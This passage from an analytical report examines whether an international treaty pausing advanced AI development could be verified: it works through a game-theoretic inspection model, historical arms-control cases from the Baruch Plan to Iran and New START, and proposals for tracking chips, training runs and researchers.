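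According to Woolf, many American analysts thought their government would lack the forces or the political will to respond even to proven Soviet cheating, and some concluded that no amount of monitoring could make the treaties worth having.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan models both requirements, timely detection and a believable response, in a single game. Two countries agree to pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. Each then decides whether to comply or to continue the paused work in secret.

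| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both advance in an open race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Each country is assumed to value survival at 1 and sole control of the future at 4, and to expect half of that control unless only one side advances. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing as the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without inspection, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

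Now suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months between the start of a breakout and the point at which the other side can no longer undo its effect. The chance that inspectors find the programme within the window is 1 − exp(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts its own work and both get the payoff of an open race, *R*. If they don't, the cheater gets the breakout payoff, *T*. Complying, which is worth *C*, is at least as good as cheating if

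*C* ≥ exp(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − exp(−*mw*)) × *R*

Solving for *m* gives

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, the treaty needs about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it in time. That is just enough, because the expected payoff from a breakout is then 32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2, or 2.5.

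Such a low chance is enough because cheating adds only 0.7 to a country's payoff, while getting caught lowers it by 1.5. Iklé's cheater breaks even when caught, but only compared with having no treaty at all, whereas Gan's cheater loses a treaty worth much more to it than the race. Restoration can therefore deter a country that values the treaty. Punishment would make the inspectors' job easier, since a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough if a caught cheater ended up with 0 instead of 1.0.

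The threat to restart also has to be believable. A country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But if the chance of catastrophe in an open race were above 53%, all else equal, it would do better to let the cheater win. A more dangerous race therefore gives both countries more reason to sign a treaty but less reason to enforce it. Gan took much of the model from a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would not restart until 6.1 months of safety research had made racing less deadly, and until then no inspection could deter a breakout.

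### What the parties will pay for

In Gan's example, inspection costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so a rate of 0.032 costs 0.86. The treaty is then worth 1.64 to each country, compared with 1.0 for the race. Before inspection costs, each country gains 1.5 from the treaty. Neither will spend more than that on inspection, which limits the rate to 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspection can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

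A treaty with just enough inspection to deter cheating gives little protection if a country cheats anyway, because a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the treaty. Even if the countries spent their whole gain on inspection, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time.

Whether the treaty holds then depends on judging the rival's payoffs correctly, which governments often fail to do. If a country secretly valued an unanswered breakout at more than about 3.9, rather than the assumed 3.2, no inspection that both sides would pay for could deter it.

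Inspection also doesn't rule out a race between countries that would both rather comply. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. How much trust remains necessary can be worked out from Gan's payoffs. With a 12-month window:

| Chance of catching a breakout in time | Findings a month | Confidence needed in the rival's compliance | Value of the treaty after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
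| 32% | 0.032 | 100% | 1.64 |
| 35% | 0.036 | 79% | 1.53 |
| 40% | 0.043 | 57% | 1.35 |
| 45% | 0.050 | 43% | 1.15 |

With only the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating, a country does no better by complying than by cheating if its rival complies, and does worse by complying if its rival cheats. It will therefore comply only if it is certain that its rival will too. Each small increase in inspection lets it tolerate much more doubt, so two suspicious governments might sensibly agree to more inspection than deterrence requires.

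### Why the treaty weakens with age

During the pause, companies keep buying chips, and Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it takes less time to catch up with the leader's paused AI.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the treaty after paying for inspection |
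|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the necessary inspection costs more than the treaty is worth, and both countries prefer the race. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but neither country would want to pay for them. A fixed rule about how quickly inspectors must discover a breakout would also fail, because ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

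Several things could change the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the treaty holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If inspection costs half as much, the treaty lasts almost as long as it needs to. The planned pause is 36 months, but a breakout that starts from month 31.8 onward could not overtake the leader before the leader is due to restart. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and more to spend on inspection.

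In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A treaty that froze the number of chips as well as the research would not weaken in this way. However, it would cost the commercial AI industry far more than a pause that let companies keep expanding their services.

### Less time between near-equals

The 12-month window depends on a follower that gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan also tries followers that start the same six months behind but do more of their own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes.

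| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the treaty holds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | Never holds |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example, which neither country would pay for unless the price of inspection fell. Both would pay if it fell to half the original price.

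Between countries with equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long the treaty holds then depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. The treaty never holds if six months of full-speed progress are enough, but it holds until month 12.4 if twelve are needed. Roussel and his co-authors found that trust matters most between evenly matched rivals, and Gan's result suggests that treaties between such rivals are also the hardest to secure through inspection.

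These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of survival and control without any evidence, and the cost of inspection is just as hypothetical. Other choices give very different results. With the original scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe, the treaty holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries have so little to gain from a pause that the treaty fails almost immediately.

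The game's assumption that a follower wins by overtaking the leader matters more than the exact numbers. In the same model, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the finish first, so the assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because it is enough for a crippling cyberattack. If it isn't, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they wrongly reported a breakout once every ten years on average, a three-year pause would have a 26% chance of at least one false report, which might lead the other country to restart the race.

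### When inspection helps an attacker

Gan counts the cost of inspection in money and other resources. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this cost is usually trivial compared with the cost of arming, and that states' real fear is exposure.

Military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Rivals who cut it by equal amounts would be no less safe and much richer, yet they seldom do. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret doesn't explain this by itself, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it.

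Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, no matter how tempting the weapon is or how slowly the other side can respond. If inspectors are certain to notice cheating immediately, a cheater gets no head start it wouldn't have had without a treaty. Both sides save the cost of an arms race in the meantime, so both prefer the deal.

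Inspectors also see things they are not there to check. A visit to look for banned missiles at a base may show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a treaty can hold only if inspection reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the treaty and use what it has learned.

A simplified example with Gan's payoffs shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose inspection is free, but each percentage point of detection adds 0.03 to what the inspecting country would get by breaking the treaty, starting from 1.0. At 50% detection, breaking the treaty would be worth 2.5, the same as keeping it. Deterrence needs at least 32% detection, so any level from 32% to 50% works. If each point adds 0.06 instead, breaking the treaty is worth as much as keeping it at only 25% detection. Deterrence still needs 32%, so no level of inspection works,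 although both countries would be better off with a treaty.

The conflict is more severe when the weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places, and more closely. Checking a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs means visiting a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could mean visiting any military base where somebody might test explosives. The severity also depends on the limit the treaty sets. A state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains less from hiding a few more than a state allowed none, so inspection can be less thorough.

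How much an inspection reveals also depends on what else the state keeps at the inspected sites. Inspecting civilian companies in a country with a free press reveals little that isn't already known, while inspecting the army of a secretive government may reveal how weak it is. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where bomb-related explosives tests had reportedly taken place. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected any deal that opened those bases to inspection, because inspectors there could have gathered targeting information for an American attack.

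### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. The most striking took place between Iraq and the United States from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

But the United States was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Iraq blocked inspectors mostly at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to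 the regime.

Coe and Vaynman, unlike Debs and Monteiro, think inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no secret programme if Iraq had let them go everywhere and stay. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which established the truth after the invasion at modest cost. But that group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting the same access by treaty.

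Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could easily see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. By contrast, factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

Inspectors could have dealt with this. They had monitored Germany's army and aviation after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the monitoring had worked. France therefore wanted inspections in any wider treaty. Britain refused because inspections would have exposed how weak its forces were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing that promise. The United States worried that inspections would reveal too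 much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, after satellites had made it possible to check compliance from space.

Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its most sensitive factories. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

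The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, which makes them important cases but doesn't show how much of that spending a safer method of inspection would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also picked the cases themselves, and the rivals had other motives in each. Their best evidence is that the same rivals, at about the same time, limited battleships but not bombers, or accepted narrow inspections after rejecting broad ones. General hostility between the rivals cannot easily explain those differences.

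### Compliance and capability

The missile sensor worked because it revealed only one fact. More generally, Woolf argues that checking compliance takes less information than intelligence agencies want. Agencies want to know how good a rival's weapons are and how the rival would use them, while inspectors need to know only whether the weapons are within the treaty's limits.

The same distinction applies to the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that racers can be safer if they know less about each other. In their model, knowledge of capability is dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close is tempted to cut its precautions. But learning that a rival has complied with a treaty and stopped gives a country no reason to hurry, and it removes one of the main reasons to race.

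Inspectors will find it harder to check compliance without learning secrets for AI than they did for missiles. An inspector who checks whether a company is training a forbidden model may see the algorithms that make its permitted models good. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that AI companies have many such secrets, including model weights and users' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the checks into the chips.

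Leaked secrets would also shorten the response window. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower that learned enough from inspections to halve its gap with the leader would need about eight months to catch up instead of twelve. Deterring it would then take 0.047 findings a month instead of 0.032, so a treaty needs more inspection when careless inspections leak secrets.

However, some knowledge of capability is still necessary, because working out how quickly inspectors must find a breakout requires estimating how far apart the two sides are and how much computing power each could put into a secret programme. The visible gap alone is a poor guide. In Gan's example, it stays the same throughout the pause while the window shrinks by more than half.

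A neutral body could collect the details and tell governments only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the conflict, but both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and keep out spies. Iraq had good reason to fear spying by inspectors. If the details leak and the treaty later collapses, the two countries will return to the race knowing exactly how close they are. For evenly matched rivals, that may be more dangerous than having had no inspections.

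## What happened when states tried to inspect earlier weapons?

Governments have tried to inspect each other's weapons for about a century, which provides some evidence of how long cheating can last and how much the cheater gains. However, the closest precedent for a treaty on a winner-take-all technology was never signed.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how to control them internationally. A board of consultants did most of the work. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, and its best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

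The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. It rejected a ban policed by inspectors because a country with its own uranium plants and reactors would already be most of the way to a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what it meant to do with them. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to work as police. Under international ownership, any national uranium plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its soil, the other countries would know at once and could start from similar plants on theirs.

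Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. As SIPRI recounts, control would arrive in stages, and the United States would hand over its own activities only as each one took effect. Until a late stage it could keep its bombs and make more. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to the authority and give up its own bomb project.

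Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out how to check compliance.

Each side's plan put the main risk on the other side. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and new information about Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have lost time. If the Soviet plan had collapsed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet project had stopped. Neither side could credibly promise to carry out its half later.

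Moscow also objected because it expected the authority to have a pro-American majority and did not want to lose its veto. Joseph Stalin might have refused any plan, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission with wide powers of inspection, but still wanted the bombs destroyed first.

The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as a form of spying. SIPRI sees little reason to doubt that both sides were sincere. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, later compared the American approach to quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

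The Soviet fear of spying was reasonable. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed an "Open Skies" agreement that would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. American leaders did fear a surprise attack. But SIPRI points out that the United States already had the weapons for a first strike against Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked good information about where to aim them. Aerial photographs would have supplied that information. Coe and Vaynman consider this kind of exposure the main obstacle to arms control.

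### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and storage of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that the programme bred germs to resist antibiotics and stored smallpox virus by the ton.

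In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected this within a year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Much stronger evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years. British and American experts later visited some of the laboratories, but Russia never opened its military ones.

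The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, but this did not give it a decisive advantage. Its biological weapons could have killed huge numbers of people, but they could not have stopped the United States from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and would expose secrets from companies and from its own biodefence research. Both problems are severe because the same small fermenters can make vaccines or weapons.

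### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors came about twice a year to confirm that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there, so they did not normally enter other buildings.

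After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that bombs need. Iraq's main method used calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and other countries had abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts were looking for them. Some of the research took place at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, in buildings that visiting inspectors did not enter.

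After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash project to build one bomb from the enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It hoped to finish within months, so two inspections a year might have been too few to detect the project. Inspectors found the fuel still in place that November, and the bombing of Iraq in January 1991 ended the project.

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. About six weeks after they first arrived, satellite photographs and a defector's account led them to a convoy of trucks carrying parts for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but they still photographed the trucks. Iraq's secret nuclear work had lasted about nine years. One or two bombs would not have let Iraq dominate its rivals, though they might have made other countries less willing to drive its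 army out of Kuwait.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at a day's notice or less and take dust samples. A few particles of enriched uranium in the dust can reveal secret work. But the protocol is voluntary, and a country under pressure can stop applying it.

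### Counting missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was easier to inspect because it banned a whole class of large objects, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors watched. Inspectors could also visit former bases at short notice, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

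Those inspections ended in 2001, after the agreed 13 years. Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile around 2008, according to American officials. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The US government publicly found Russia in violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, after years of failing to change Russia's behaviour (Dodge 2026, *Enduring Arms Control Myths*). Russia denied the charge throughout. The new missile made it easier for Russia to threaten Europe, but Russia could already put missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.

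The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited long-range nuclear weapons. The first, signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped deployed warheads at 1,550. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted the warheads on it. Covers hid the warheads' design. Each side could also count the other's silos and submarines by satellite.

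The two sides halted these inspections in March 2020, during the Covid pandemic and almost six years before the treaty expired, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the main limits. The State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024, but was confident that it had not done so on a large scale. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large build-up even without inspectors.

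New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Donald Trump turned him down. In a statement quoted in TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said experts should work on a better one. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

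Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China usually refuses to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether he has dropped it.

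The end of the treaty does not put either side in immediate danger of defeat. Analysts cited in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* expect that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years. Even 500 more would put a country only about a third above the old limit, and the other side would have time to add its own.

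### Iran before and after the deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran came closest to applying the idea of a response window. Before it, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal lengthened this to about a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), its uranium stock and the level of enrichment. Inspectors monitored the supply chain from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, the dispute procedure could take up to 24 days. Many of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

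Iran mostly complied. It twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and corrected this each time. The IAEA was still reporting compliance when the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors also found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The IAEA linked these mainly to a weapons programme that had ended years before the deal.

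By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran could have made the material for the first one in a week or two, down from a year, although building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

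Attempts to bring inspectors back have failed. In November 2025 the IAEA's board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. That June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (AP, 2026, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*). Within days they disagreed about what it meant. Trump said Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", while Tehran said it had made no such decision (Sim, 2026, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*). The memorandum expired on 17 August, before the planned peace talks had begun (MercoPress, 2026, *The Washington-Tehran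 memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*).

In November 2026 the IAEA's director told its board that inspectors in Iran had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, writes that strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running, but nobody outside the country can account for its highly enriched uranium. The attacks made it harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, but they also caused outsiders to lose most of their knowledge of what it already had.

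### The dispute over the record

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that American arms control has mostly failed. In her view, authoritarian governments sign treaties to restrain democracies and break them when the terms become inconvenient. She adds that elected governments are then slow to acknowledge the violations, because they would have to admit that their own treaty had failed and ask voters to pay for more weapons.

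Dodge's best evidence comes from the years between the world wars. Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, but built it to 41,700. A British official who had helped negotiate a naval agreement with Germany said the main safeguard was the signatories' good faith. Everyone could see that Germany was building a battleship, but its weight was harder to judge. British officials did not fully accept the true figure until six years after construction began, when Britain had already sunk the ship and the Soviet navy had shared its own estimate.

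Inspectors had almost unlimited access to Germany for several years after the First World War. Dodge quotes the disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who blamed a lack of enforcement after 1925 rather than the inspection system itself. She sees a similar lack of enforcement in a later case. American intelligence discovered a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the US government called it a violation in 1985, and the Soviet Union admitted it in 1989. Dodge attributes the admission to political change in Moscow rather than American pressure.

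Her argument about weak responses is more convincing than her contrast between honest democracies and dishonest dictatorships. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Democracies have also demanded inspection to avoid agreements they did not want. According to SIPRI, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, although he must have known they would probably refuse. Americans were also wary of being inspected themselves. When a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists touring their defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not welcome Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

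Defenders of arms control see predictability as its main benefit. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that good agreements help countries avoid dangerous and expensive build-ups. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that without limits or inspections, each government is more likely to plan for the worst. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that bombing cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb, so a verifiable deal that also benefits Iran has the best chance of keeping it from building one.

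The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, but this does not settle the dispute. Defenders of arms control can credit the treaties, while Dodge would say that relations between Washington and Moscow improved first and made the treaties possible. She cites the strategist Colin Gray, who thought arms control was impossible between real enemies and unimportant between friends. His claim is too strong, since Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 and signed the first agreement limiting long-range missiles less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. But the agreement left both sides free to add warheads to their missiles, and they added thousands.

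Dodge recommends that the US Congress, before approving a treaty, require the government to say which violations are most likely and how it would respond to each. Supporters of treaties have good reason to want this too, since a planned response is easier to believe.

### When one success would be enough

The historian Niall Ferguson calls for a détente based on AI arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he compares today's AI race with the Cold War nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s. But nuclear treaties could survive a good deal of undetected cheating, because the cheaters gained little from it.

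| Violation | Time before outsiders had strong evidence | What the cheater gained |
|---|---|---|
| German battleship *Bismarck* | About 6 years | A ship 19% over the limit, which sank on its first mission |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 14 years | Weapons it could not use without risking nuclear retaliation |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 9 years | No bomb before the 1991 war |
| Russian cruise missile | About 6 years | A mobile version of missiles it could already base elsewhere |

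Such delays would be far too long for a winner-take-all technology. In Gan's main example, inspectors need a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within the 12-month response window. If they took nine years on average, as in Iraq, their chance would be about 10%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to inspectors. The Soviet biological programme faced no inspectors, and those in Iraq were checking only declared material. Once they could go anywhere, they found the calutrons in weeks. But they had a defector to guide them, and Iraq accepted that access only after losing a war. The table also leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.

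Most of these treaties limited weapons that countries needed in large numbers. A government that hid ten extra missiles when its rival had a thousand was barely closer to victory, so inspectors could miss ten and the treaty could still work. With a winner-take-all technology, a single hidden project might be enough to win, so inspectors would have to find every project, and find it before it succeeded. Britain could still sink the *Bismarck* without knowing the ship's true weight, but a follower that misjudged a successful superintelligence project might have no way to respond.

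A treaty on such a technology would therefore have to forbid activities that come well before success. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan did this by banning national uranium plants as well as bombs, and the Iran deal did it by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. That margin also matters if a party leaves openly, as the United States did in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and took several more years to come within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. Other governments had plenty of time to respond but did not agree on how.

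An early limit also forbids harmless work. Uranium plants, for example, make fuel for power stations, and Iran has always insisted on its right to run them. The further a limit lies from the weapon, the more peaceful activity a country has to give up and the more it will want in return.

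## Can AI development be inspected?

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit the training of large models, because training happens well before any attempt to use a superintelligence and requires many specialised chips. Inspectors can find and count chips, but they have much more trouble detecting ideas, and a good enough idea can greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

### What inspectors could look at

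Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Governments would have to work out their locations from sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise visits. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though they will soon far outnumber the old ones. A hidden stock large enough to train a forbidden model is just as dangerous however many other chips exist.

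At a declared data centre, inspectors would check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones (inference). They could also ask for records of each training run, repeat a random sample of the steps and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, 300 random checks would find at least one 95% of the time. The records would also have to account for every hour of every chip. Otherwise a developer could keep accurate records of a permitted project on half its chips and run a forbidden one on the rest.

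Inspectors could also track people. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable AI, and inspectors could interview them and protect those who report violations. Large secret teams are easier to expose than small ones. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of revealing the project. A team of 50 would then have a 64% chance of exposure within a year, and a team of ten only 18%. In Gan's main example, a treaty needed a 32% chance of detection within twelve months.

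### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a detailed draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The drafters think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so the case for the treaty does not require that much pessimism.

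The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

These limits are low enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

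Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 500 trillion useful operations a second each, about half their maximum, they would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only two weeks to reach 10²². The chip rule therefore helps enforce the ban much more than it helps monitor smaller runs.

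A low limit also makes violations harder for inspectors to detect, because a smaller hidden site could reach it. The table shows roughly how large a site would have to be to reach various limits in three months. The figures assume the same speed and price per chip, and 1.4 kilowatts of electricity for each chip and its cooling.

| Operations | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
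| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | $800 million | 36 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | $80 million | 3.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | $8 million | 0.4 megawatts |

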